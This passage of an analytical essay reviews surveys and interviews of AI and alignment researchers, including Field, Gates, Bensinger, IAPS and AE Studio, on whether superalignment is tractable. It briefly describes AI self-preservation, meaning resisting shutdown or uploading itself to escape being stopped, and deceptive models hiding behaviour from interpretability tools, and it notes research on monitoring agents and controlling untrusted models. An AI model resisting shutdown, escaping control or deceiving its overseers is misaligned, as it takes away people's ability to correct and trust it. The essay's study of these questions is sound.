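| Instrumental convergence | AI systems with very different goals tend to share some subgoals, such as staying switched on | 63% | 21% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | AI should pursue what people would want if they were wiser and better informed | 77% | 8% |

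According to the paper's abstract, only 21% "had heard of" instrumental convergence, but 21% is the share who knew it at least fairly well. The scalable oversight row is the most informative for superalignment, because the core of that problem is supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. Most respondents had either never heard of scalable oversight or had only heard the phrase.

However, people can understand an idea without knowing its name. Of the same respondents, 43% had at most heard of empirical risk minimisation, which means choosing the model with the smallest average error on the training data. Many of them presumably do this at work. Although 63% didn't know what instrumental convergence was, 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge spontaneously in sufficiently advanced AI systems. Field's percentages are therefore a better measure of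 how many people have read the alignment literature than of how many have considered its arguments.

The sample is small and unusual. Field emailed 1,090 people, and about 10% responded. Most of those contacted had published at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, but the list also included about 100 PhD students, about 20 of Field's LinkedIn contacts, and safety researchers from the Cambridge fellowship that funded the survey. Safety researchers made up 9.3% of the respondents. Their average scores on the survey's statements are all multiples of one seventh, so they probably come from seven people.

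Field also asked everyone to rate nine statements on a five-point scale, and the answers tended to group into two outlooks. In the first, AI is a controllable tool that will have no goals of its own and that people can always turn off, and talk of catastrophe is overstated. In the second, AI is an uncontrollable agent that will develop drives of its own, and technical researchers ought to be concerned about catastrophic risks. Respondents with the "tool" outlook generally wanted AGI sooner.

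The correlations show only which answers tend to go together, and many people gave mixed answers, so the respondents don't divide into two separate camps. For example, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. These figures add up to 120%, so if the same people rated both statements, at least a fifth of them agreed with both. The two answers are consistent, because a person can think that newspapers exaggerate a danger and still want engineers to pay attention to it.

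None of the nine statements is about whether alignment can be solved. The closest is "Safety work often slows important progress and wastes time", and only 17% agreed with it. Most respondents apparently don't consider safety work a waste, but "safety work" can mean anything from testing a self-driving car to aligning a superintelligence. The 35% who agreed that people can always turn off a badly behaved AI may think superalignment has an easy solution. Classing them as sceptics about AI risk would obscure that they are, in a sense, the most optimistic respondents.

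### Does unfamiliarity cause scepticism?

The respondents who were least familiar with safety ideas were also the least concerned about catastrophe. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from not knowing the literature than from disagreeing with it. If so, opinion should shift as more AI researchers learn about alignment. But scepticism may also be the reason some researchers don't know the literature, since someone who thinks AGI is centuries away has little reason to read about scalable oversight.

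In either case, the relationship is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and agreeing that catastrophic risks are overstated is −0.23. Squaring this gives about 0.05, so familiarity accounts for roughly 5% of the variation in the answers.

In another, more striking comparison by Field, 15% of those who knew at least a fair amount about scalable oversight agreed that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the others. Some of this difference comes from the seven safety researchers. None of them can have agreed, because their average on that statement was 1.29 out of 5, and even one agreement would have made it higher. Suppose that all seven were among the roughly 25 respondents who knew about scalable oversight. About four of the 25 agreed, so without the safety researchers the figure would be four out of 18, or 22%. The remaining difference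 could well be chance. People who choose a career in AI safety will naturally know its vocabulary and take its problems seriously, and this alone can produce a correlation between the two.

An experiment can separate these explanations, and Field ran a small one. Each respondent read a short passage, chosen at random from four, and rated the nine statements again. Three passages were warnings about advanced technology: one by Stuart Russell on alignment, one by the technologist Bill Joy and one by the AI writer Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was an ordinary news article that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk. Concern rose slightly after the reading, but not by enough to rule out chance, and the passages had similar effects. This is weak evidence against the idea that sceptics only need to hear the arguments. The reading took less than five minutes and only 87 people got that far,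 about 22 per passage, so the experiment could have detected only a large effect.

Longer conversations may have more effect. In early 2022, Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, talked with 97 AI researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each about the risks of advanced AI, and emailed most of them five or six months later. *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment* reports that Gates got replies from 82 of the 86 people emailed, and that 51% said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs. There was no comparison group, and Gates says it is hard to know what the effect was. Some of the 51% may have become more confident that the arguments are wrong. Still, half is a lot for a single conversation, and it suggests that many researchers had not made up their minds.

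Other findings fit the idea that sceptics avoid the subject because they are sceptical. Gates found that people were rarely concerned about AI risk unless they thought AGI would happen, while having heard of AI safety or alignment made only a small difference. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, people who had thought little or very little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median extinction risk of 5%, the same as the median for all respondents. If lack of knowledge made people unconcerned, their median should have been lower.

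Unfamiliarity therefore seems to explain only a small part of the scepticism. Whether a researcher expects AGI probably matters more, although nobody has tested this experimentally. More concern would not necessarily mean more confidence in research, either. Someone who reads about scalable oversight for the first time may become both more worried and less hopeful.

### What researchers said when they could explain themselves

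Gates's interviews took place in February and March 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and the interviewees were thinking of much weaker systems than today's. The interviews are now mainly of historical interest, but they remain a useful record of why researchers reject the alignment problem, because each person had most of an hour to explain.

According to *Interviews*, the project's website, 92 of the 97 people came from a random selection of submissions to two leading machine learning conferences, and the other five were outside recommendations. *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* explains that Gates wanted these five for their opinions about safety. The invitation to the other 92 didn't mention AI safety. Gates wrote in a forum comment that the response rate was generally very low, which biased the sample towards friendly people.

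Gates asked the interviewees when AGI would arrive, if ever, and then discussed two arguments with them. The first was that highly intelligent systems will fail to optimise exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. The second, which some interviews never reached, was that such systems will have an incentive to prevent people from shutting them off. Gates (2022) described the most common objections and replies to them in a talk at Stanford that June.

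| Objection | What it implies | Gates's reply |
|---|---|---|
| AGI will never happen | The question of aligning it does not arise | Evolution produced human intelligence, and engineers are in many ways more efficient than evolution |
| The normal progress of AI will solve alignment | The field is on track without a special effort | Perhaps not, given who is building the systems and what their goals are |
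| People can physically stop the system | Control is easy | A system that reasons well may expect this and could upload itself to the internet |
| Humans have alignment problems with each other too | Imperfect alignment is tolerable | Advanced AI could have much more power than most people and much stranger values |
| Nobody can predict how future systems will fail until they are closer | Research is not tractable yet | True if AGI is centuries away, but it may be only decades away |

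The people who made these objections would give similar answers on a questionnaire. But someone who expects normal progress to solve alignment thinks it is fairly easy, while someone who says nobody can predict the failures may think it is extremely hard. Only the last objection in the table is about tractability. Gates found it quite persuasive and pointed out that people who worried about alignment in the 1950s could hardly have made much progress, since they knew nothing about deep learning.

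The objection about normal progress is the hardest to assess. Gates called it a "point of confusion". It could mean that companies will have to align their systems to sell them, so the market will pay for the research. That is plausible for faults that customers notice. In superalignment, however, people can't check the system's work, and customers won't demand fixes for faults they can't see. An interviewee might have had an answer to this, but a ticked box would not have recorded it.

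The interviews also show that some of these opinions were unsettled. Of the 95 people who responded to the argument about designers' intentions, at some point in the conversation 55 called it valid and 58 called it invalid, so at least 18 did both. Gates reports that nine of the 30 people who said AGI would never happen also estimated when it would. A questionnaire would have recorded only one answer from each of these people as their opinion.

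In an interview, the interviewer can influence the answers. Gates believed that AGI would probably arrive within a lifetime and that alignment needed much more research, and often argued with the interviewees. Some of them may have said they changed their minds only to be polite. The number of people who accepted an argument is therefore poor evidence of what AI researchers in general think. The list of objections is better evidence, because one person who sincerely holds an opinion is enough to show that it exists.

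Researchers who found both arguments valid tended to have a higher h-index, a measure of how much a scientist has published and how often others cite that work, and to work at higher-ranked universities. The correlation with university rank was moderate, at 0.37 among 67 people. Gates compared many variables without correcting for the number of comparisons, so some of these correlations may be flukes. Still, they make it harder to argue that only researchers who know little about AI take alignment seriously.

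Gates also asked 55 of the interviewees whether they would work on alignment. Three already did, and 13 were interested but had reservations. Agreement with the arguments did not predict interest well. Gates's impression was that researchers treated the question as a practical one about whether they were free to change direction and whether alignment was related to their current work. They were more interested in concrete problems that suited their skills than in general philosophical arguments.

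## Surveys that ask whether more safety research would help

The surveys of AI researchers measured how much they worry about AI and how hard they find alignment, but asked little about whether more research would help. Two smaller surveys of specialists came closer to asking this. In 2021, Rob Bensinger asked people working on long-term AI risk how likely humanity is to suffer a disaster because it does too little safety research. In the winter of 2024–25, a team led by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, asked specialists which areas of safety research an extra $10 million would noticeably advance. Both groups thought research could help a fair amount. But Bensinger's question assumed far more research than anyone is going to do, and the IAPS question was about much smaller problems than aligning superintelligent systems.

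### Bensinger's two questions

Bensinger worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit whose researchers are among the most pessimistic about alignment. In May 2021 he sent a survey to about 117 people at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind, two university institutes and the funder Open Philanthropy, including some who had recently left OpenAI. As Bensinger (2021) reports in *“Existential risk from AI” survey results*, 44 of them answered these two questions:

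1. How likely is it that the future will be drastically less valuable than it could have been because humanity doesn't do enough technical AI safety research?
2. How likely is the same loss because AI systems don't do what the people deploying them intended?

The median answers to the two questions were 20% and 30%, and the means were about 30% and 40%. Individual answers to the first question ranged from about 2% to 98%. ChatGPT came out eighteen months later, so the survey recorded what a small group thought before most of today's alignment research existed. It is still worth studying because hardly anyone else has tried to separate the danger from what research could do about it.

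The second question is close to an ordinary P(doom) question, restricted to misaligned AI. The first compares the future we will get with one in which people did much more research. To show how much more he meant, Bensinger added a note saying that respondents could imagine an otherwise unchanged world in which ten thousand top researchers, running as computer emulations of their brains, work on technical safety for what feels to them like 200 years and finish well before anyone builds AGI.

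That comes to two million researcher-years. The roughly 600 full-time researchers whom Transformer counted in 2025 would need more than 3,000 years to do as much. So a high answer to the first question suggests that the respondent thinks alignment is solvable in principle and that the field isn't on track. It is weak evidence of whether they think alignment is tractable, since someone can believe that two million researcher-years would solve a problem and that the next thousand would make hardly any progress on it.

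A low answer is even harder to interpret, because the respondent may see either little need for research or little hope that it would work. For example, someone who thinks misaligned AI will almost certainly not ruin the future might answer 5% to both questions. Someone who thinks it almost certainly will, and that research could hardly ever prevent it, might answer 5% to the first question and 95% to the second.

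### What the gap can reveal

Bensinger included the second question partly to tell such people apart. On the simplest reading,

answer 1 = answer 2 × share of these failures that the vast research effort would prevent

The optimist's share is then 100% and the pessimist's is about 5%. Dividing the means of all respondents, 30% by 40%, would imply that the effort prevents about three quarters of the failures.

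Not all respondents read the questions this way. At least five gave a *higher* answer to the first question, which the formula doesn't allow. One of them thought that such a large effort might also fix coordination failures, such as nuclear war. Another was thinking of AI dangers other than misalignment that also have technical solutions.

A large gap doesn't have to mean despair about alignment research either. A respondent who answered 20% and 50% regarded work on how AI is deployed as very important and assumed that it didn't count as technical research. Someone who answered 20% and 90% called technical research necessary but not sufficient. The most informative comment came from a person who answered 26% and 66%, and who gave three reasons for the difference:

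- Researchers may solve alignment, but whoever builds the decisive system may apply the solution badly or not at all.
- Aligned systems may always be less capable, so that competition favours the others.
- Solving alignment may be impossible.

Only the last reason implies that the problem is unsolvable in principle, and the two percentages don't show how much of the 40-point gap it explains.

The size of the gap, and so how much faith these specialists seem to have had in research, also depends on whether one uses means or medians. Bensinger's *Predict responses to the “existential risk from AI” survey* (2021), a companion post, gives separate figures for the 22 people who named an employer other than MIRI. Their mean answers were 18.7% and 27.8%, which would imply that research prevents two thirds of the failures, while their medians of 10% and 26% would imply less than two fifths.

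*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Carlier, Clarke and Schuett, 2021) reports answers from 75 of the 135 researchers at leading AI safety and governance organisations who were sent the survey in August 2020. Their median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI was 10%, and the mean was 23%. When asked to suppose that the communities then most concerned with the problem, such as effective altruists, put no further money or work into AI safety and governance, they gave a median of 25% and a mean of 32%.

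This question asked respondents to imagine losing work that people were probably going to do, rather than gaining two million years of it. The nine-point difference between the means suggests that respondents expected the work to avert more than a quarter of the risk. That is closer to a belief in tractability than anything in Bensinger's survey. But "safety and governance" includes lobbying for regulation as well as alignment research, and many respondents were judging the usefulness of their own communities.

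### Imagining vastly more research

Many of Bensinger's respondents wrote that their probabilities were uncertain or unstable. Bensinger had asked them to imagine a world with much more technical safety research and everything else unchanged, but several found such a world hard to believe in. One respondent thought a civilisation willing to spend that much on technical safety would also put far more effort into governance and ethics, and didn't know how to allow for that. Another argued that a society that waits for such a project to finish must be willing to give up a lot of competitive advantage, and that this patience alone would remove most of the danger.

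Respondents also disagreed about what the imaginary researchers do. One would have been much more optimistic if the ten thousand researchers built the first AGI themselves than if they gave a blueprint to a company that might ignore it. This respondent assumed the blueprint and answered 15% and 30%, but said the two answers would have been basically equal if the researchers built the AGI. Another ignored the thought experiment and pictured alignment research going "much better". A reader of the companion post predicted that the researchers would soon notice that the biggest remaining problems weren't technical, and would turn to moral philosophy and political science under another name.

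So the 44 people answered several different questions. Bensinger is only partly responsible for this, because anyone who asks whether research would help has to specify how much research, who does it and who listens to the results. A respondent who rejects one of these assumptions has no good way to answer.

### Who answered, and what outsiders expected

The answers varied widely between organisations. The table shows the mean answers of the 27 people who named their employer, next to the guesses that one reader posted in advance.

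| Organisation | Too little research: guess | Too little research: result | AI not doing what was intended: guess | AI not doing what was intended: result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 11% | 13% | 15% | 21% |
| Future of Humanity Institute, Oxford | 7% | 19% | 11% | 27% |
| Open Philanthropy | 6% | 16% | 8% | 35% |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI, Berkeley | 15% | 39% | 18% | 39% |
| MIRI | 50% | 70% | 60% | 80% |

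Nobody named DeepMind. The reader correctly expected MIRI to be the most worried group but guessed too low in all ten cases, which they attributed to their relative optimism about AI risk. Another reader predicted a mean of 14% and a median of 6% for the first question, both less than half the actual figures. Bensinger guessed too high. In 2017 he predicted that at least 80% of the safety researchers at five of these organisations would give more than a 10% chance to a claim much like his first question. In the survey, 11 of the 19 technical and strategy researchers who named one of the five did so (58%). People who followed the field closely could not reliably predict what its specialists thought.

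MIRI's respondents were by far the most pessimistic, but their two means are fairly close together. On the simple reading, this would mean that they expected a vast research effort to prevent seven eighths of the failures. People can think the world's chances are poor and still believe that the problem has a solution. However, MIRI's row describes only five people, and some of the other rows describe hardly more.

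Bensinger's response rate of 38% was much higher than that of the surveys of AI researchers. People at MIRI made up 19% of the respondents who named an employer, only slightly more than their 15% share of those invited. But he warned that opinions may have affected who responded, and that respondents may have been influenced by knowing that he considered the risk high. Selection into the specialty also matters, and a commenter on *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk*, a 2023 forum post, objects to citing such results without mentioning it. The commenter also doubts that a probability someone gives when asked reflects a stable belief, and Bensinger's own respondents had expressed similar doubts about their answers.

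### Rating research areas one by one

A survey can avoid imaginary worlds by asking about a fixed sum of money. Alignment researchers had already rated research directions in a 2024 survey by the company AE Studio, but O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, used a much longer list and told the raters what "tractable" meant. They divided technical research on AI reliability and security into 105 areas and asked specialists how far they agreed with two statements about each:

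- *Importance*: solving the area's core problems and applying the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in economic damage.
- *Tractability*: about $10 million of additional, targeted investment over the next two years would produce significant, measurable advances on the area's underlying problems.

The answers ran from "strongly disagree" (1) to "strongly agree" (5). For each area, O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the average importance by the average tractability and called the result the area's "promise". Take debate, in which AI systems criticise each other's reasoning and a person judges which has the better argument. Ten specialists rated it, with averages of 4.1 for importance and 3.5 for tractability, so

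promise = 4.1 × 3.5 = 14.35

out of a possible 25. This put debate 32nd.

Multiplying importance by tractability makes sense if a funder wants areas that do well on both, but the product doesn't show which score is low. Protecting a model's weights with stricter access controls scored 4.75 for importance and 2.75 for tractability. Building AI systems with architectures that people can formally verify scored 3.92 and 3.33. Both have a promise of 13.06, but specialists saw the first as a vital problem that the money would do little to solve and the second as middling on both counts.

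The product also depends on an arbitrary choice of numbers for the answers. Iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), a method for training AI systems with the help of weaker ones, has a promise score of 12.89, slightly below access control. Numbering the same answers from 0 to 4 instead of 1 to 5 would put IDA ahead, at 6.67 to 6.56. Small differences in rank are therefore meaningless, even setting aside who answered the survey.

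O'Brien and colleagues invited 515 researchers, starting with people who had written papers that exemplified each area, and 53 took part. They asked people to rate only the areas they knew. On average, about five people rated each area, and 29 of the 105 areas got too few ratings to be ranked. Forecasting new AI capabilities ranked first, based on importance ratings from three people and tractability ratings from four.

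### Where the areas close to superalignment fell

The survey's scalable oversight category had five areas. The table adds a sixth, eliciting latent knowledge, which O'Brien and colleagues placed under interpretability. It also bears on oversight, because a supervisor could rely on a more capable system if there were a way to find out what that system really knows.

| Area | Idea | Importance | Tractability | Rank of 76 |
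|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | AI systems criticise each other and a person judges | 4.10 | 3.50 | 32 |
| Eliciting latent knowledge | Find out what a model knows but doesn't reveal | 4.25 | 3.25 | 39 |
| Better elicitation from humans | Get more considered and consistent preferences from people | 3.60 | 3.67 | 43 |
| IDA | Weaker AI systems help to train stronger ones by splitting up hard tasks | 4.00 | 3.22 | 47 |
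| Recursive reward modelling | Break a task into parts that are easier to score, then build up | 3.22 | 3.13 | 63 |
| Reinforcement learning from AI feedback | AI systems give the ratings that people give in RLHF | 3.10 | 2.80 | 69 |

Between eight and ten people rated each of these, more than for most areas but still very few. If individual ratings typically differ from the average by about one point, the margin of error for ten randomly chosen raters would be about 0.6 points, so the survey can't show that debate is more tractable than recursive reward modelling. It does suggest that raters were lukewarm about the group as a whole. The five scalable oversight areas average about 3.3 for tractability, just above "neutral", while all 76 ranked areas average about 3.5.

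The people who rated scalable oversight had chosen it as a field they knew, and many had presumably worked on it. This should have raised their tractability scores, so it is more significant that the scores were lukewarm and that these respondents were still not sure $10 million would achieve much.

That could be a view about the amount of funding rather than the problem itself. Large AI companies already work on some of these methods, so a specialist might think an extra $10 million is too little to matter. O'Brien and colleagues interpret some of the results this way. They list eliciting latent knowledge and IDA among the areas whose importance most exceeds their tractability, and suggest that such areas may need larger and longer programmes.

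Two areas of research on supervising AI systems did much better. Monitoring the actions of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, ranked 4th, with a tractability score of 4.22 from nine people. Methods for controlling models that their developers don't trust ranked 15th, with a score of 4.25 from only four. Developers can test such methods on today's systems and see whether a monitor caught the bad action, but they have no comparable test for systems that outperform everyone who evaluates them.

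The survey's executive summary recommends that funders support "scalable oversight tools" in the next two years because of their high promise and strong expert consensus. The five areas in the scalable oversight category ranked between 32nd and 69th, so the recommendation fits the results only if it refers to tools for monitoring agents. It is therefore not evidence that specialists consider superalignment tractable.

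None of the 105 areas is about having AI systems do alignment research, which is the plan that OpenAI announced in 2023 and that Leike still defends. The closest area, designing tests for whether AI can do AI research, was one of the 29 with too few ratings.

### What "tractable" meant to the raters

O'Brien and colleagues emphasise that 52 of the 53 respondents rated at least one area 4 or higher on both importance and tractability, and they call this "broad optimism". This is a weak test of optimism because the average respondent rated about ten areas. If each area independently had only a 30% chance of meeting that threshold, 97% of people who rated ten areas would still rate at least one that highly. The result does show that respondents generally don't consider all safety research futile, but few people who publish safety research would hold that view anyway.

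The tractability statement was also modest. A specialist could agree with it if she expected measurable advances in one area within two years, even if she didn't expect anyone to solve that area's problems or think the solutions would still work on a superintelligence. The importance statement did concern solved problems, but a failure in a hospital's software could meet its threshold of 100 deaths. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that their definitions disadvantage long-term research, because they wanted advice that funders could act on soon rather than bets on grand challenges, which would include superalignment.

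A specialist could therefore agree that nearly every area on the list is tractable and still consider superalignment hopeless. Tomas, the invented respondent who thinks alignment research is premature, could give 5 out of 5 to monitoring today's agents. Conversely, someone could expect debate to solve most of superalignment by 2040 but give debate 2 out of 5 because she doubts that two years and $10 million would produce anything measurable.

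## The 2024 AE Studio survey of alignment researchers

In early 2024, AE Studio, a software and data science consultancy that also does alignment research, asked alignment researchers whether current research is on track to solve alignment before AGI. Fewer than one in ten thought it was. They still had some hope of significant progress before AGI, and were more hopeful than they expected their colleagues to be.

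### Who filled in the form

About 125 people took part. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports that AE Studio found nearly all of them by posting on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, where it also recruited for a companion survey of effective altruists. The company promised to donate $40 to charity for each respondent who was an alignment researcher with current grant funding. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) puts the donations at $3,720, or $40 for each of 93 people. A few more respondents may have qualified, because the company did not donate for forms that arrived after 9 March.

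Most respondents were under 30, and about 40% had spent two or more years in the field. About 18% said they led or helped lead an alignment organisation.

The survey used a convenience sample and defined "alignment researcher" loosely. A reader commenting on AE Studio's recruitment post, *Survey for alignment researchers!*, asked whether someone who had only taken an introductory course counted. The company replied that "anyone who is associated with alignment" should take the survey and could describe their background on the form.

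One commenter on the results had abandoned the survey because it was long and asked about things that didn't interest them. The commenter suspected that the people who finished it were mostly junior and that many of the "leaders" ran small or informal groups. AE Studio replied that about 80% of respondents had funding for their work, about 75% had done it for more than a year, and some were from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research.

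The figures on funding and experience are good evidence that the respondents weren't mostly hobbyists. The list of employers is weaker evidence, since a single respondent was enough to put OpenAI on it. The commenter is probably right about the leaders, because 18% of 125 people is about 22, and respondents named only about two dozen organisations, several of them tiny. So the survey mostly shows what young, funded researchers who read LessWrong thought, and is less informative about senior staff at the largest companies.

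### How many thought the field was on track

Respondents chose from five options, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The most common answer to the statement about being on track was "somewhat disagree". AE Studio shows the full distribution in a chart, and the repository *Alignment survey dashboard* holds the anonymised data.

The "one in ten" figure comes from the company's website. Longterm Wiki's *AE Studio* preserves a copy of the site from March 2026, in which the figure links to the survey. If the figure counts everyone who agreed at all, at most 12 of the 125 did. At least 90% would then have chosen one of the other three options, so "somewhat disagree", the most common answer, would have drawn at least 30%. The figure doesn't show how many people disagreed and how many picked the middle option.

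Non-response bias is less of a threat here than it was for the AI Impacts majorities, because the result is so lopsided. If 10% of respondents thought the field was on track, researchers who thought so would have to be nine times less likely to respond than the others for their true share to be half, and three times less likely for it to be a quarter. A factor of nine is hard to believe, but a factor of three is conceivable, because people who consider alignment nearly solved may spend little time on a forum where many writers consider it desperately hard.

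The meaning of the disagreement is less certain. The statement sets the deadline at AGI, which AE Studio did not define, and superintelligence may come much later. Someone who expects AGI-level systems to do most of the alignment research, as OpenAI planned in 2023, could think the problem will be solved after AGI but before superintelligence. That person would have to disagree with the statement despite considering superalignment on track.

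### Hopeful, but not on track

AE Studio also asked about hope for significant alignment progress before AGI. Berg and colleagues report that respondents were significantly more optimistic than they had predicted the community would be, or at the very least were "explicitly not pessimistic".

These answers are consistent with the first result, because significant progress is a much lower bar than solving the problem. Ines, the invented respondent who thinks research works but that there is too little time for it, would deny that the field is on track and still hope for progress. Real people hold both views too. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, complains that hardly anyone is working seriously on the problem, but also calls it "a solvable problem, if we get our act together".

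The comparison with colleagues also doesn't show that respondents were very hopeful. If, hypothetically, they averaged 3.2 out of 5 and predicted 2.5 for the community, their average would be well above their prediction but barely above the middle of the scale. Some of their hope may also reflect temperament. The respondents who led organisations included a group who scored as extremely optimistic on general statements such as "I see myself as someone who is an optimist".

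More than 60% of respondents supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development. This fits the same combination of views, since extra time is most useful to people who think research can make progress. It does not prove that respondents hold those views, because someone who considers alignment hopeless has an even stronger reason to want a pause.

Together, the answers suggest that many respondents considered alignment tractable but not on track. The evidence for "tractable" is much weaker than the evidence for "not on track", because it comes only from a question about hope, which didn't address whether research would cause the progress.

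### Superalignment as one approach among several

Respondents also rated how promising they found various research directions. AE Studio took its categories from *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety*, an overview of the field on the same forums. From most to least popular, the order was:

1. Evaluations, which test what models can and will do, and interpretability, which studies how they work inside.
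2. Methods for controlling the behaviour of models, such as removing deception or making their goals more robust.
3. "Make the AI solve it", with superalignment as the most prominent example.
4. Theory, including provably safe designs and corrigibility, the property of accepting correction from people.

AE Studio used "superalignment" more narrowly than the rest of this discussion does, to mean OpenAI's plan to have AI systems do the aligning rather than the problem the plan was supposed to solve. A respondent could therefore rate the plan poorly and still think that superintelligent systems can be aligned.

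The large companies were more enthusiastic. *Shallow review of live agendas* describes them as "betting the farm on scalable oversight", which it puts in the same category, and warns that the bet relies on there being no huge jumps in capability. Respondents may have doubted that assumption. Or they may have thought the approach was sound but that companies were already funding enough of it, since "promising" can mean either likely to succeed or worth adding another researcher to.

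AE Studio also suspects that evaluations and interpretability are popular because researchers can make tangible, measurable and prestigious progress on them in the short term, although these fields may not lead to a solution. The specialists in the IAPS survey similarly rated monitoring today's AI agents as more tractable than scalable oversight. MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, found nearly the same order of preference among its summer 2024 applicants and the mentors who wanted to take part. The applicants and mentors were choosing what to work on, so the chance of a publishable result within months would naturally have influenced them.

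One survey result counts against the idea that the wish for quick rewards makes theory unpopular. AE Studio measured how strongly respondents preferred a smaller sum of money now to a larger one later, and those with a stronger preference liked theory slightly more, with a correlation of 0.19. This is weak evidence because the correlation accounts for less than 4% of the variation, AE Studio tested many relationships, and patience with money may have little to do with patience in research.

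AE Studio asked only for a single rating of promise, so the ranking doesn't show whether respondents were judging feasibility or near-term reward. Either way, it is poor evidence about whether superalignment is feasible, because evaluations ranked highest, and an evaluation can reveal that a model is misaligned without showing how to fix it.

### What researchers thought their colleagues thought

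AE Studio asked respondents to rate each statement twice, first as "I think X" and later as "I think the alignment research community as a whole believes X". Comparing the two sets of answers shows whether respondents were right about what other alignment researchers think.

Interviewers usually try to exclude such hearsay. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a series of interviews from March 2023 to February 2024, required participants to answer from their own picture of the world rather than defer to others. AE Studio, by contrast, collected the hearsay deliberately. The table compares the two sets of answers as reported in the company's write-up. Only the 65% figure comes from a later company post, *The case for a negative alignment tax*, which uses the survey to argue that alignment can make AI systems more capable.

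| Subject | Respondents' own views | What they expected of the community |
|---|---|---|
| Significant alignment progress before AGI | Hopeful, or at least not pessimistic | Not particularly hopeful |
| AGI within five years | Most did not expect it | Expects it |
| "Advancing AI capabilities and doing alignment research are mutually exclusive goals" | About 65% disagreed | Agrees |
| Alignment should be more multidisciplinary | More than 55% agreed | Lukewarm |
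| Most promising research directions | Evaluations and interpretability first, theory last | The same order |

Respondents predicted the ranking of research directions well. They could see which topics their colleagues worked on, but could not as easily see how hopeful those colleagues were or when they expected AGI. On those subjects, people may judge the field by its most vocal members. In free-text answers, some respondents described the community as small, insular and too strongly influenced by a few thought leaders.

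On this evidence, a researcher's remark that "everyone in the field is pessimistic" is a less reliable guide to the field's views than a survey. The results also give less reason to assume that what prominent researchers say in public reflects what most of their colleagues believe. Confusion about where the community stands seems to have lasted. *Community polls on alignment controversies II*, from a more recent series of polls, reports that people the organisers talked to had "very different intuitions" on the question.

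The mismatches may also reflect who took the survey. Respondents predicted the views of the whole community, but AE Studio compared their predictions with the views of the 125 people who responded. If senior researchers at the big companies expected AGI soon and rarely took the survey, the predictions could be right about the field and wrong only about the sample. The accurate predictions about research directions are some evidence against this, since an unrepresentative sample should have produced errors there too. But the sample could differ from the field on timelines and still share its research preferences.

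The two questions also aren't quite parallel. If 60% of researchers agreed with a claim, 40% disagreed, and everyone knew it, all of them could reasonably answer "somewhat agree" when asked whether the community as a whole believes the claim. A chart would then show a split field next to a unanimous prediction, although nobody had made a mistake. AE Studio suggests that a future survey could ask people to predict the whole distribution. Until one does, the convincing errors are those in which respondents predicted that the community leaned one way and their own answers leaned the other, as happened with AGI timelines and capabilities research. The result on hope is less clear, because respondents' own views may have been close to neutral.

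### The sponsor's interest

AE Studio says prominently in its write-up that it wants to pursue neglected approaches to alignment. A finding that current research is not on track supports that strategy, as the company itself concludes. It also warns readers not to treat the ranking as a reason to abandon theory, the unpopular category that would include most of its own approaches.

AE Studio's interest in the result matters most for its choice of question. Being "on track to solve alignment before AGI" is a demanding standard that few researchers in any young field would claim to meet. The IAPS team set a low standard and reported optimism about research it wanted funders to support. Both questions were reasonable, but each standard made the sponsor's preferred answer more likely.

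AE Studio has also overstated the result. On the page that Longterm Wiki preserves, it attributes the result to "top alignment researchers", although the survey was open to anyone associated with alignment. On a more recent page, it says that fewer than one in ten alignment researchers "believe today's methods will solve the problem". The present tense and lack of a date make the result sound current. The wording also changes the claim, because someone who expects today's methods to fail may still think the field is on track if they expect better ones to arrive in time.

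The free-text answers need more caution than the ratings. AE Studio had a language model summarise them because there were so many and because it had strong opinions of its own. AE Studio then picked out four main points, which it calls "opinionated". Unlike the UCL team's hand-sorted categories, the model's summary doesn't show how many people held each view. AE Studio writes that respondents "continuously" echoed the view that the field needs additional approaches. But one of its three questions asked what they considered neglected in alignment research, which invites that kind of answer. The original responses are public, so readers can check the summary against them.

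### Answers from early 2024

AE Studio published the results with a data tool that used GPT-4 to answer readers' questions. Models and alignment practice have changed a lot since then, which could have moved opinion in either direction.

Some researchers have become more hopeful. Transformer reports that David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. But the same article describes some of the biggest problems as far from solved. There is also less time to solve them. Most respondents did not expect AGI within five years of the survey, a period that ends in early 2029 and is more than half over. Researchers who still expect AGI in the 2030s have two and a half fewer years to prepare than they had at the time of the survey,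 and those who now expect it sooner have lost more time.

The ratings of research directions are also out of date. Respondents rated the "make the AI solve it" direction while OpenAI still had a superalignment team. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* finds "no named successor" to that team's programme and lists no public alignment agenda for the company.

AE Studio does not appear to have repeated the survey, and nobody else seems to have asked a comparable group about the same statement. Two polls of the AI safety community in 2026 used different questions and respondents, so they can't show whether the share who consider the field on track has changed since 2024.

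## Two polls of the AI safety community in 2026

Two organisations polled the AI safety community in 2026, and neither asked whether superalignment is tractable. In February, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security asked attendees how likely a catastrophe is and which risks deserve more resources. Starting in June, Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML), a group that wants AI systems to have compassion for all sentient beings, ran two rounds of polls on contested statements about alignment.

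Someone who considers superalignment tractable could have given both of the poll answers that sound like bad news for alignment research. The Summit attendees leaned slightly towards spending less on misaligned AI, and 84% of CaML's voters thought that deceptive AI systems will be able to hide unwanted behaviour from the tools researchers use to look inside them.

### Who answered at the Summit

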